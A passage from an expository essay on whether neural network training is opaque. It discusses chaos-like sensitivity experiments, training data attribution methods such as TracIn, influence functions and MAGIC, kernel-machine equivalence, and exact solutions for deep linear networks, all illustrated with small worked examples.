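Starting from w = 0, the final w is therefore a weighted sum of the correct answers, with recent answers counting for more. With η = 0.5, the last answer has weight ½, the one before it ¼, and the one before that ⅛. For A and then B, whose correct answers are 1 and 0, this gives ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.25, as before. This training is incremental and depends on the order, yet anyone who knows the order can say exactly how the parameter resulted from the data. By Søgaard's test, order-dependent training is therefore not sufficient for opacity.

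The formula works because each answer's weight depends only on how long ago it came, not on the other answers. This stops being true when two parameters multiply each other. Suppose the model computes a × b × x. The slope for a contains b, so an example's effect on a depends on what earlier examples did to b, and no fixed list of weights describes the outcome. This model has only two parameters and is linear in x, but its training is much harder to summarise. In a large network, billions of parameters affect one another's slopes in this way. Even when the order of the examples is known, training is hard to explain because there are so many updates and they interact.

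Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training data in every update, so it has no data order. If order were the only source of training-opacity, this method would be transparent. Søgaard does not discuss it, but in a footnote he calls k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into groups around movable centres, training-opaque because its result depends on where the centres start. This suggests he would call full-batch gradient descent training-opaque too.

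The same is true of the model a × b × x. If its only training example has input 1 and correct answer 1, any pair of parameters whose product is 1 has zero loss. With small steps, training that starts at a = b = 0.5 ends at a = b = 1, but training that starts at a = 2 and b = 0 ends near a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. So removing the order of the examples does not make the result independent of the run's history. But a complete record includes the starting values too, so random initialisation can be only part of the answer. The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion that incrementality is the source, because ordinary k-means uses all the data at every step.

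Søgaard also estimates how much a person would have to summarise to make training transparent. For n parameters and m batches, his estimate is at least m × n² interactions, which he describes as the number of updates to n parameters. That description doesn't match the formula, because each batch changes each parameter at most once, so there are at most m × n updates. For Gensyn's OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters and was updated 80,957 times, m × n is about 130 trillion, while m × n² is about 2 × 10²³, more than a billion times as many.

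The larger number counts the effects of each parameter's value on the change in every parameter, batch by batch. These effects may be the better thing to count, since a list of changes omits the reasons for them. But neither number measures how long an explanation has to be. The code, the data and a seed take up far less space than the changes they generate, and a good theory might be shorter still. Søgaard himself suggests predicting the final parameters from a few dozen characteristics of the dataset, and concedes that this would skip the step-by-step history.

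### Training as a complex system

Even researchers with full access to a training run often cannot explain what happened in it, so Stein and Raidl look for the cause in the nature of the training process. Their term, learning opacity, is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity. It includes not understanding why one run learns faster than another or why a run settles where it does, as well as how the data produced individual parameters.

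Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, which is a state and a rule for how the state changes. The state is the full set of parameter values, the rule is the learning algorithm, and the training data are the environment. They argue that this system resembles the complex systems of nature, in which many interacting parts produce an ordered whole without central control. Scientists find those systems hard to understand for several reasons, and Stein and Raidl ask whether each reason also applies to training.

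They begin with sensitivity to initial conditions, which means that a small difference at the start can lead to very different behaviour later. A ball on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side, depending on a tiny displacement. Their numerical example is the logistic map, a rule that biologists use as a simple model of a population:

x(n+1) = r × x(n) × (1 − x(n))

Here x is the size of the population on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is its growth rate. With r = 4, a population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.530 after ten steps, and one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996.

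After one step, the populations that began at 0.51 and 0.52 are almost equal, at 0.9996 and 0.9984. But the next value depends on the distance from 1, which is four times larger for the population that began at 0.52. After two steps, the populations are at about 0.0016 and 0.0064. Near zero, each step multiplies the value by about four, so the population that began at 0.52 is now one generation ahead of the other. This lead makes a large difference later, when the values swing widely from one generation to the next.

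For r = 4, the logistic map has an exact formula. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. Sensitivity to initial conditions can therefore be fully explained, even though it limits how far ahead someone can predict from an imprecise measurement.

In the natural sciences, this sensitivity also makes theories hard to test. Better measurements may not improve a sensitive weather model's forecasts even if the model is right, so scientists can have the right equations and be unable to confirm them. Stein and Raidl recognise that researchers with a complete record of training do not have this problem. They argue that sensitivity instead limits pragmatic understanding, since researchers mostly cannot foresee what a given way of choosing the starting parameters will do.

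In 2010, Glorot and Bengio compared strategies for drawing a network's starting parameters at random. The strategies used the same type of distribution with different settings. Some left more neurons saturated, meaning their outputs barely responded to changes in their inputs. The slopes for the parameters feeding a saturated neuron are close to zero, so training hardly changes them. For one common type of neuron, the choice of strategy changed the error on new images by as much as 12 percentage points. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues showed that a network could learn a task under one strategy and fail to learn it under another, although the two distributions differed in only one setting.

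But these experiments do not show the kind of sensitivity seen in the logistic map. Changing the distribution's spread rescales all the starting parameters at once, which is more like drawing populations from a different range than moving one population from 0.51 to 0.52. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a small change, and they say that the strategy matters more than the exact values. If so, initialisation is a setting like the learning rate, and researchers can learn its effects. Kaiming He and colleagues recommended a spread that depends on the number of inputs to each neuron, so that signals neither die out nor blow up as they pass through the layers. An engineer who knows this can foresee that a much smaller spread will cause trouble in a deep network. Stein and Raidl are right that few such rules exist, but this one came from the research they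 cite.

### Changing one bit

Experiments on the starting values themselves support them much better. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then repeated the training identically, except that they changed the last binary digit of one parameter's starting value in the first layer. Such a change could turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

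A change in the tenth decimal place made the two models' accuracies diverge early in training. They were 25.74% and 25.56% after one epoch, 33.45% and 31.12% after two, and 41.27% and 30.85% after three, a gap of about ten points. By the end of all 500 epochs, the gap had almost closed, with the original model at 90.0% and the altered one at 90.12%.

Summers and Dinneen call the final models substantially different, which is much clearer from their answers to individual images than from their accuracy scores. The researchers trained 100 models for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. When only the starting parameters varied, two models gave different answers on 10.7% of the test images on average. The figure was 10.6% when only the data order varied, and 10.5% when the only variation came from rounding in a low-level GPU library. When everything varied at once, it was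 10.7%. Accuracy typically varied by only about a quarter of a percentage point from run to run.

Changing a single bit, in a different parameter each time, varied performance about as much as any of these sources did. This explains why the sources have such similar effects and why combining them adds no further variation. Each one alters some parameter slightly, and training then amplifies the difference to about the same level. A small language model showed the same pattern. The results are also evidence against Søgaard's emphasis on data order, since runs with the same order but different starting parameters end up just as far apart.

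The effect appeared only in networks with more than one layer. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, the changed model stayed close to the original throughout training. This fits the contrast between the model wx, where the effect of each example fades, and the model a × b × x, where the parameters affect one another's slopes. Both models train incrementally, so incremental training cannot explain the difference.

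In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) investigated when in training a small change matters. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, slightly changed the copy's parameters, and trained both versions on the same batches in the same order. To check whether the two trained networks were really different, they blended their parameters in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. If the blends have a much higher loss than the two networks, there is a "loss barrier" between the networks, a sign that training has settled in separate regions of low loss.

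At the start of training, nudging a single parameter reliably produced a barrier. After 0.5% of training, the same nudges had much less effect. Halfway through, only very large nudges, around a tenth of the scale of the starting parameters, still had an effect. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, and so were networks whose learning rate rose more gradually at the beginning, but no setting the team tried removed the early instability.

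Two networks can look different just because their neurons are in a different order. To check for this, Kwok and colleagues rearranged the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, but the barriers did not shrink. They conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, though they cannot rule out that a better matching method would lower the barriers.

The sensitive period was surprisingly short, given that Summers and Dinneen found nearly as much variation when they kept runs identical for the first 50 epochs and introduced randomness only afterward. But they let the randomness continue until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread in accuracy. Kwok and colleagues found that two networks without a barrier between them still differed somewhat internally, probably because such networks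 can disagree about individual images. So a single late change may leave a network in the same region of low loss but still alter some of its answers.

Pre-trained models are usually far more stable than new ones, but more pre-training does not always make them more stable. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of the language model BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million updates and trained each further on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the checkpoint with 2 million updates was the least stable. They saw a similar decline in OLMo checkpoints that they trained on mathematics problems.

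The comparison with chaos is also only partly right. In a standard chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially at first. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in either the distance between the parameters or the height of the barriers. However, *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports a clear exponential phase, lasting about 30 epochs, in a shallow network that learned to read handwritten digits with a large learning rate. Whether training is strictly chaotic probably depends on settings such as the learning rate. Stein and Raidl do not require strict chaos, only that small differences can eventually have large effects. They avoid the usual measure of chaos because it describes infinitely small errors over an infinite time.

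### Feedback and data

Their second reason is feedback between the parameters and the gradient in the update rule. They compare this to predators and prey, where the number of prey limits how often a predator hunts successfully, and each successful hunt reduces the number of prey. In such systems, scientists often cannot derive a formula for the behaviour of the individual parts, so they run simulations with too many steps for anyone to check.

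Researchers who study training can run it directly, so they don't need to simulate it. But they too lack a usable formula for individual parameters in realistic networks, so they run experiments and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl think opacity enters at this point. They cite a 2024 paper by Herrmann and colleagues, who complain that experimenters favour their own methods, measure little besides performance, and work with poorly defined concepts. The experimenters' statistical tests also rest on assumptions that rarely hold, and some of their findings have failed to replicate.

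These complaints are serious, but they are mostly about how people do experiments, and better experiments would answer many of them. They do not show that training is inherently opaque. Feedback does not always prevent a formula, either. The one-parameter model contains the same loop, and the parameter's final value is still a simple weighted sum. Stein and Raidl note that scientists can describe mathematically how predator and prey populations rise and fall without following any individual animal. They recommend looking for similarly coarse quantities in training, which would be much easier to understand if it had them.

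The third reason is that training depends on its data as a natural system depends on its surroundings. Some ants forage all day in mild weather but stop at midday when it is hot. Order can matter too, since a plant that gets a lot of sun before any water will dry out. A network has to depend on its data in order to learn, but experts often cannot foresee which data will have which effect. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which the order of easy and difficult batches changed how quickly a network learned. They also ask whether this dependence on data makes explanations less general, so that an account of one run would not apply to a run on other data. They found no studies of this and leave the question open.

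Stein and Raidl cite a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang, who altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference. After retraining, the model changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl infer that the two training runs followed different paths, and that nobody could have predicted this by looking at the image.

The case is weaker evidence than it appears. Koh and Liang seem to have retrained only the final layer of an existing network. With the usual loss functions, this problem has essentially one best solution, which training will approach from any starting point. The result would then show that the best solution depends on the data, which is true of any method of learning, and would be little evidence about complex dynamics. Koh and Liang also calculated their alteration, using a method that estimates in advance how changing a training image will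 affect the model's answers, so the effect was predictable, though not by eye.

The one-bit experiments imply that retraining a model once without a text cannot isolate that text's effect. Many of the new model's answers will differ from the old one's, but many would also have differed if the researcher had kept the text and changed one bit. The researcher would have to train many models with the text and many without it, then compare the averages. This would show the text's average effect under that training recipe, not its effect in the one run that produced the original model.

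### Whether the limit lies in training or in people

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of training itself, not from missing access or cognitive limits. This is hard to reconcile with their own standard for understanding. For both initialisation and data, they argue that researchers lack pragmatic understanding because they cannot foresee the results. But what someone can foresee depends on their abilities as well as on the system. A mind that could work through 80,957 updates as easily as people add two small numbers could predict the results of both the logistic map and OPEN-1B. Søgaard makes human ability part of his definitions, both of which refer to what experts can say on inspection. In his view, everything inside a network is open to inspection, but there is too much of it for people to take in.

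Stein and Raidl could reply that if training has no shortcuts, any mind, however clever, has to go through all the updates. That would be a fact about training, but they would have to show that no shorter route exists. The features they describe are not enough to show this, because all of them occur in systems that people understand well. The logistic map at r = 4 is extremely sensitive to its starting value, yet it has an exact formula. Predators and prey form a feedback loop that a few equations describe. The one-parameter model depends on the content and order of its data, but a short rule gives the result. Stein and Raidl accordingly conclude only that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible".

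How much experts can foresee also depends on what they want to know. Someone who has trained the CIFAR-10 classifier a hundred times can predict that the next run will score about 90%, but not which images the new model will classify differently from the previous one. Nor can they explain afterwards, without redoing the calculation, why any one parameter has its value.

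## Adding up the effects of individual updates

Anyone who has the record can redo that calculation. The most literal way to explain a training run is to go through it one update at a time. The change in a model's loss on a test example from the start of training to the end is the sum of the changes at each update.

Suppose the one-parameter model from the hand calculation is tested on the input 1, whose correct answer is 1. The test loss is ½(w − 1)², which starts at 0.5 because w starts at 0. If training uses A first, w moves to 0.5 and the test loss falls to 0.125, a change of −0.375. B then moves w back to 0.25 and the loss rises to 0.281, a change of +0.156. The two changes add up to −0.219, which is the total change in test loss. If training uses B first, B changes the loss by 0 and A changes it by −0.375.

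Both accounts are exact, but B's share of the change in loss depends on the order, just as its effect on w did.

Neither account shows what would have happened without an example. In the run that starts with A, A's entry is −0.375. In a rerun without A, B leaves w at 0 and the final loss is 0.5, which is only 0.219 higher than with A. The difference between 0.375 and 0.219 is 0.156, which is B's entry. B raised the loss only because A had already moved w, so the increase depended on both examples, but the accounting assigns all of it to B.

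### Tracing the loss with gradients

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) turned this accounting into a method called TracIn. In the ideal form of TracIn, an example's score is the total fall in the test loss over all the updates that used the example. The scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the test loss during training. Examples with positive scores are called "proponents" and those with negative scores are called "opponents".

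The ideal form requires updates that use one example each, and training that way would be far too slow, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. When an update uses a batch, there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among its members. Pruthi and colleagues therefore estimate the change from the slopes:

score of z for test example z′ = sum of η ∇ℓ(w, z) · ∇ℓ(w, z′) over the updates that used z

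Here ℓ is the loss on a single example. The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is positive if a small step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on z′. In a batch of 1,000 examples, each example's product is divided by 1,000.

At w = 0, the slope is −1 for both A and the test example, so A's score is 0.5 × (−1) × (−1) = 0.5. The predicted change in loss is therefore −0.5, but the true change is −0.375 because the slope flattens as w approaches 1, while the estimate assumes it stays constant. Smaller steps reduce the error. With η = 0.1, the estimate is −0.1 and the true change is −0.095. Pruthi and colleagues compared estimated and real changes for 100 images of handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978.

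Computing these products for every update requires replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses only saved checkpoints and treats the model as if it had seen every example at each one. The resulting scores can be quite wrong. If B comes first and the only checkpoint is the final one, at w = 0.5, B gets a score of −0.125, although its update did nothing. Pruthi and colleagues see some advantage in ignoring the order, since the next run will have a different one, but the score then describes what an example would tend to do rather than what it did in this run.

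"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tested TracIn on the CIFAR-10 photographs by giving 10% of the training images wrong labels. A mislabelled image tends to have a high TracIn score on itself, because it is an outlier and training on it lowers the loss for its wrong label. When the images were ranked by these scores, more than 80% of the wrong labels were in the first fifth of the list. Rankings from two rival methods put fewer than half of them there. This is good evidence that TracIn helps people clean a dataset, but weaker evidence that its scores explain an ordinary prediction.

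### The same accounting for parameters

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided the change in loss among the parameters instead of the examples. They call the method Loss Change Allocation. For a small step, each parameter's share is its slope times the distance it moved, and the shares add up to the change in loss:

L(after) − L(before) ≈ sum over parameters of (slope × movement)

L is the loss on the whole training set, even though each update uses only a batch. Because the slopes change during each step, the researchers averaged them over its start, middle and end, and used more points where necessary. This kept the total error below 1%.

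A parameter "helps" at an update if its share lowers the loss, and "hurts" if its share raises it. In the run that starts with A, w helps at the first update, which lowers the average loss on A and B from 0.25 to 0.125. It hurts at the second, which raises the average to 0.156, because the update on B alone moves w away from the best value for the two examples together.

In real networks, parameters hurt almost as often as they help. Lan and colleagues measured several small image classifiers and found that, averaged over all updates, between 50.2% and 57.8% of the parameters with any effect were helping. For a ResNet (a common type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, the figure was 50.66%. Most parameters helped about half the time, so the learning was not due to a small group of them. The ResNet's parameters reversed direction every 6.7 updates on average. Most of the movements cancelled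 out, leaving a small net improvement.

Updates to the first and last layers of the ResNet raised the loss overall, consistently over ten runs. When the researchers froze the first layer at its random starting values, the result did not improve, because other layers, especially the neighbouring ones, then reduced the loss less. Freezing the last layer did improve the result. The researchers needed these new runs to find out which layer was worth freezing, because the accounting showed only that updates to both had raised the loss.

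### Estimating what happens without an example

The direct way to find out what an example contributed is to retrain without it, but doing that for every example in a large dataset would take millions of runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a shortcut from statistics, which they also used to design the altered training image that changed a model's answers. An influence function estimates how the best parameters would shift if one example counted slightly more, and what that would do to the test loss:

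influence of z on z′ = −∇ℓ(w, z′) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w, z)

The Hessian, H, is a table of how much the loss's slope along each parameter changes when each parameter moves. Its inverse converts a push on the parameters into a shift of the minimum. The shift is small in directions where the loss curves sharply and large where it is nearly flat.

For A and B, the average loss is lowest at w = 0.5, where H is 1 and the slopes for A and the test example are both −0.5. The influence of A is therefore −0.25 per unit of extra weight. A has a weight of one half in the average, so the formula predicts that removing it will raise the test loss by 0.125. It actually rises by 0.375, because the minimum moves to w = 0 without A. Removing half the data is too big a change for an estimate based on slopes to be accurate. The order of the examples does not affect the estimate, because the formula describes a model that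 is already at the minimum.

Large networks rarely settle at a minimum of the loss. Pruthi and colleagues note that developers seldom train modern models to even moderate convergence. The loss is also usually flat in some directions, so the Hessian H has no inverse unless someone adds a "damping" constant to its diagonal. And for a model with OPEN-1B's 1.61 billion parameters, H would have more than two billion billion entries, so people have to use rough approximations of it.

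Unrolled differentiation avoids these problems by treating the whole run as one long formula. Suppose A's loss counts a times and B's counts b times. After training on A and then B, the parameter is

w = 0.5a × (1 − 0.5b)

With a = b = 1 this gives 0.25, as before. The slope of w with respect to b is −0.25a, so the formula shows that B's effect depends on A. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the method can account for changes in the learning rate and for an example's position in training, which influence functions leave out. It also does not require the model to have converged. Because the full calculation needs a lot of computing resources, Bae and colleagues approximate it by splitting the run into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as statistically constant within each, as *Better Training Data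 Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains.

For the run with A first, the methods give these figures for how each example changed the test loss:

| Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change at the example's own update | −0.375 | +0.156 |
| TracIn, at every update | −0.500 | +0.125 |
| TracIn, at the final checkpoint only | −0.281 | +0.094 |
| Influence function at w = 0.5 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
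| Unrolled differentiation | −0.188 | +0.188 |
| Actual rerun without the example | −0.219 | +0.156 |

All of them have the right sign, and for A, unrolled differentiation comes closest to the rerun. But reruns can mislead too. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, even though the pair matters a lot. Pruthi and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer tracing what each example did.

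### Whether the scores survive another run

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) showed how unstable such scores can be. K and Søgaard trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and As from Bs. In one experiment, they trained four versions of a network that differed only in their starting parameters. For each of 200 test images, they used each version to score all the training examples (about a thousand), then compared the rankings.

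For the digits, the rank correlation between versions was 0.01 for influence functions and only 0.04 for scores from retraining without each example. The checkpoint form of TracIn reached 0.83, but two versions still shared only 56% of their top tenth. When only the order of the data varied, the ideal form of TracIn scored 0.43 and the checkpoint form 0.95. Small adjustments to the damping constant also changed the influence function scores a lot.

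K and Søgaard call all the methods they tested extremely sensitive, which seems too strong for those with correlations above 0.8. The result for retraining is more serious, because other researchers use retraining as the standard for judging the estimates. But K and Søgaard's tasks may exaggerate the problem. The networks were at least 95% accurate, and one digit in a thousand makes almost no difference to such a model, so the rankings may mostly reflect noise. Pruthi and colleagues also found noise when they estimated the effect of single digits.

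According to K and Søgaard, the scores are unstable because a change in loss depends on both the example and the model's current state. B's two entries, 0 and +0.156, are about the simplest case of this. K and Søgaard recommend averaging the scores over many model states. The averages were more stable, and averaged TracIn scores were the best at finding training examples planted by an attacker.

A training example's effect can vary from one run to another and still be well defined within each run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes this idea precise. According to the paper, earlier methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average if the data were different. These methods cannot predict the part of the result that depends on the seed. *MAGIC* therefore fixes the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice. The data alone then determine the outcome,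 so removing any given set of examples has exactly one effect.

The method calculates the unrolled derivative exactly. After training, a program works backwards from the last update to the first. At each update, it restores the model's state and works out how much the weight of each example in the batch affected the final test loss through that update. It stores only some of the states and recomputes the others as needed.

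To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and measured the loss on test examples. They repeated this with many random subsets and compared the predicted losses with the true ones. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they trained further on examples of instructions and answers, it was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing. Part of this gap is probably because the existing methods were built to predict average behaviour, while this test used them to predict a single run.

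These results answer the objection that attributions for a particular run are meaningless because they change with the seed, but they hold only under fairly narrow conditions. The predictions get less accurate as more data is removed, noticeably so at 20%. Training also has to be "smooth", which means roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training routines are not smooth and that essentially no known attribution method can work well on them. This fits the experiments in which Summers and Dinneen changed one bit of one parameter and got a substantially different network, which no estimate based on slopes would have predicted.

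Researchers can often find a smoother variant of a training routine. They can also train for a few hundred updates first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method cannot account for the data in those updates. Kwok and colleagues found that small changes matter most at the beginning of training, so starting later may leave out some of the most consequential data. Both language models in the tests had also been trained already, and Ilyas and Engstrom attributed behaviour only to the data they added.

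The amount of computation required also limits the method. Each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, that is about 15 minutes on one GPU. For a large language model, explaining one answer in terms of all its training data would take several times as much computation as training the model.

### A network as a sum over its training data

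Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued more boldly that such sums make deep networks approximately kernel machines. A kernel machine is an older type of model that keeps its training examples and answers a new input by comparing it with each of them, using a measure of similarity called a kernel. Domingos argued that deep networks are therefore close to models that simply memorise the data, though people often credit them with discovering new ways to represent it, and that this makes the networks' parameters much easier to interpret.

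His proof applies the accounting to the model's output instead of its loss. When a model trains on an example xₙ, its output for another input x shifts too. The size of the shift depends on the model's error on xₙ and on how well the gradients of the two outputs line up. With squared loss, adding up the shifts over the whole run gives:

final output for x = starting output for x − (1/N) × sum over examples of ∫ (error on xₙ) × K(x, xₙ) dt

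N is the number of examples, K(x, xₙ) is the dot product of the output gradients, ∇f(x) · ∇f(xₙ), and the integral is over training time. Integrating K alone over that time gives the "path kernel". In the model wx, the gradient of the output with respect to w is x, so K is 1 when both inputs are 1. The sum for the run with A first is then 0 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is the same sum that gave the final parameter.

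The formula is exact for smooth models and infinitely small steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes that it still holds if the learning rate varies during training. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) derived a version for steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the squares of the learning rates. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for classifiers trained with the usual loss, by following the gradients along each step.

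The mathematics therefore holds up well, but the comparison with kernel machines is more doubtful. An ordinary kernel machine gives each training example a fixed coefficient, whereas the coefficients in the theorem also depend on the new input. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence hard to interpret, and point out that only the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) also treats the dependence on new inputs as a limit on the usefulness of earlier results.

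The kernel, K, also changes as the model learns. For the model a × b × x, K is (a² + b²) × x × xₙ. If training takes a and b from 0.5 to 1, the similarity of the input 1 to itself rises from 0.5 to 2. The network's parameters determine which inputs count as similar, so a network could learn a new way to represent its data and still satisfy the formula, because K would include the new representation. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that deep networks only memorise.

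Courtois and colleagues found that the kernel helped them understand networks that had learned simple tasks perfectly, but it helped less with a network that had to recover a shape from its boundary.

### When an example mattered, and why

Adding up an example's effects over the whole run can also hide a change of sign. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Early on, training on the dog helped the network learn the sparrow's features, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, training on the dog made the sparrow's features harder to learn. These effects may cancel in the total, making the dog seem to have had little influence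 even though it affected learning at both stages.

Retraining without the dog showed the same pattern. Lee and colleagues also left an example out for only part of the run, which had the largest effect when its estimated influence was greatest. In the Pythia language models, they found that opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, at first helped the model predict each other but soon hindered it. They made these estimates by sampling many slightly altered copies of a checkpoint and checking whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together. The theory behind the estimates describes an idealised kind of learning, and Lee and colleagues concede that there is still a gap between it and real training.

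They can explain why the dog began to hurt the sparrow because they already knew what the network was learning at each stage, from its internal representations and from earlier mathematical work on the same model. The scores showed which example mattered and when, but scores don't usually show why.

With language models, people rarely have that knowledge. *Under the Influence* (2026) examined the ten training sentences with the most influence on each of several factual questions, for models trained on Wikipedia. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both of the relevant names, such as Germany and Berlin for a question about Germany's capital, and 66% mentioned just one. The model might have learned something it needs for the answer from a sentence about Germany that leaves out Berlin, or the sentence might merely resemble the question in its wording. We can't tell which from an influence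 score, because it is a single number summed over all the parameters.

*Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (2021) traces how each layer's representations changed during training, but its explanations are still mostly lists of influential examples and classes. In the hand calculation, A helped because the model's answer was too low and A raised it. This is easy to explain because we can see what w does. To explain why a sentence about Germany helped, we would similarly need to know what the parameters it changed do in the network.

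## Mathematical theories of how networks learn

Lee and colleagues could explain why training on the dog began to hurt the network's performance on the sparrow because theorists had already worked out how that kind of network learns. The theorists used the learning rule and a few statistics of the data, rather than a sum of updates, to derive that the network would separate animals from plants before it separated mammals from birds.

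A mathematical explanation of training starts from the training recipe and a summary of the data, and derives a feature of the training trajectory, such as the order in which a network learns things or where training stops. The record of a run is then useful mainly for checking the derivation.

The model a × b × x is a small example. With one training example, whose input and correct answer are both 1, training in small steps moved the model from a = 2 and b = 0 to about a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. The update rule explains why it stopped there, which a list of the updates would not. At each step, a changes in proportion to b × (1 − ab), and b changes in proportion to a × (1 − ab). So a² and b² always grow by the same amount, and a² − b² keeps its starting value of 4. Training stops when ab = 1, and the only positive numbers that meet both conditions are about 2.06 and 0.49. The same argument covers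 every other starting point. For instance, if a and b start equal, they stay equal and both end at 1.

Some theorems guarantee an outcome without showing why it occurs. A standard result in optimisation is that every update lowers the loss as long as the loss surface never curves too sharply for the learning rate. Real training often violates this condition, and the result doesn't explain why training works in those cases. Rahimi wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that mathematics for its own sake would not help the field. He wanted simple theorems and experiments that would let researchers pass on what they had understood.

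The most ambitious goal, which *Neural networks* (2023) calls a gold standard, is an exact formula for a network's error at every moment of training, on both its training data and new data, for any depth and any dataset. Nobody has one, so theorists have solved simpler networks exactly and looked for quantities in real networks that behave simply.

### Solving a deep linear network

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the nonlinear steps. Each layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network can compute only what a single layer could. But *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) points out that adding a hidden layer dramatically changes training, because parameters in different layers multiply each other. The smallest example is the model a × b × x. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out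 how larger deep linear networks learn.

A table summarises how strongly each input goes with each output in the data. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into independent patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength, s. If the inputs are animals and plants and the outputs are their features, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate dogs from cats.

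Under certain assumptions, each pattern gets its own a and b, which follow the same equations as the small model, except that their product has to reach s instead of 1. If a and b start out equal, the product u = ab measures how much of the pattern the network has learned, and it grows at this rate:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Here τ is one divided by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up, then slows again as u approaches s. The solution is

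u(t) = s·E / (E − 1 + s/u₀), where E = exp(2st/τ)

and u₀ is the starting value. With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 3 reaches half its final value at t ≈ 0.95. By then, a pattern of strength 1 has reached only about 6% of its own, and it does not get halfway until t ≈ 2.30.

A smaller starting value separates the two patterns further in time. With one millionth, the value Saxe and colleagues used in their simulations, the strong pattern climbs from 10% to 90% between t = 2.1 and t = 2.9, and the weak one between t = 5.8 and t = 8.0. The loss barely changes between these climbs, so someone watching the run would see two sudden improvements separated by a plateau. The same equation applies throughout, so no particular update triggered either improvement, although an observer might go looking for one.

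The equation also shows that the stages come from the hidden layer, because strong patterns get so far ahead only when two layers are multiplied together. In a network with a single layer, the parameter w for a pattern of strength s changes at a rate of s − w. It changes quickly at first and then slows down, and if it starts at zero, it gets halfway to s at t ≈ 0.69 however strong the pattern is.

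Psychologists had long used nonlinear networks to model how infants learn broad conceptual categories first and then divide them into narrower ones. According to *Neural networks*, a 2019 analysis by Saxe and others found that deep linear networks reproduce much of this development qualitatively. These networks explain well why coarse distinctions come first, because the explanation requires only that those distinctions be stronger patterns in the data.

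The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and vary equally, the loss is the squared error, every update uses all the data, and the steps are tiny. It also assumes that the starting parameters line up with the patterns in the data so that the patterns don't interfere, which people don't arrange in practice. To see how much this alignment matters, Saxe and colleagues trained networks from small random starting values on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching family tree. The learning curves stayed fairly close to the formula, with some delay because the patterns competed. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer behaved similarly, though they warned that this probably depended on the task.

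A more serious limit is that a linear network cannot learn most of what makes neural networks interesting. It can't even learn to report whether exactly one of two switches is on. So the theory can suggest why a nonlinear network learns in stages, but not what it learns at each stage if that goes beyond weighted sums. Stein and Raidl doubt that usable formulas exist for realistic networks. The deep linear network does not prove them wrong, but it shows that a system of interacting parameters can have a simple solution when described in terms of patterns instead of individual parameters.

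### Networks so wide that their features do not change

Physicists derive the ideal gas law by assuming infinitely many particles, and the result works well for gas in a real container. Theorists have tried a similar approach with neural networks by letting the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit.

The kernel K, the measure of similarity in Domingos's formula, normally changes as a network learns. In a very wide network with the usual scale of starting values, each parameter hardly moves, but there are so many parameters that the output can still change a great deal. In this limit, K stays as it was at the start, and researchers call it the neural tangent kernel.

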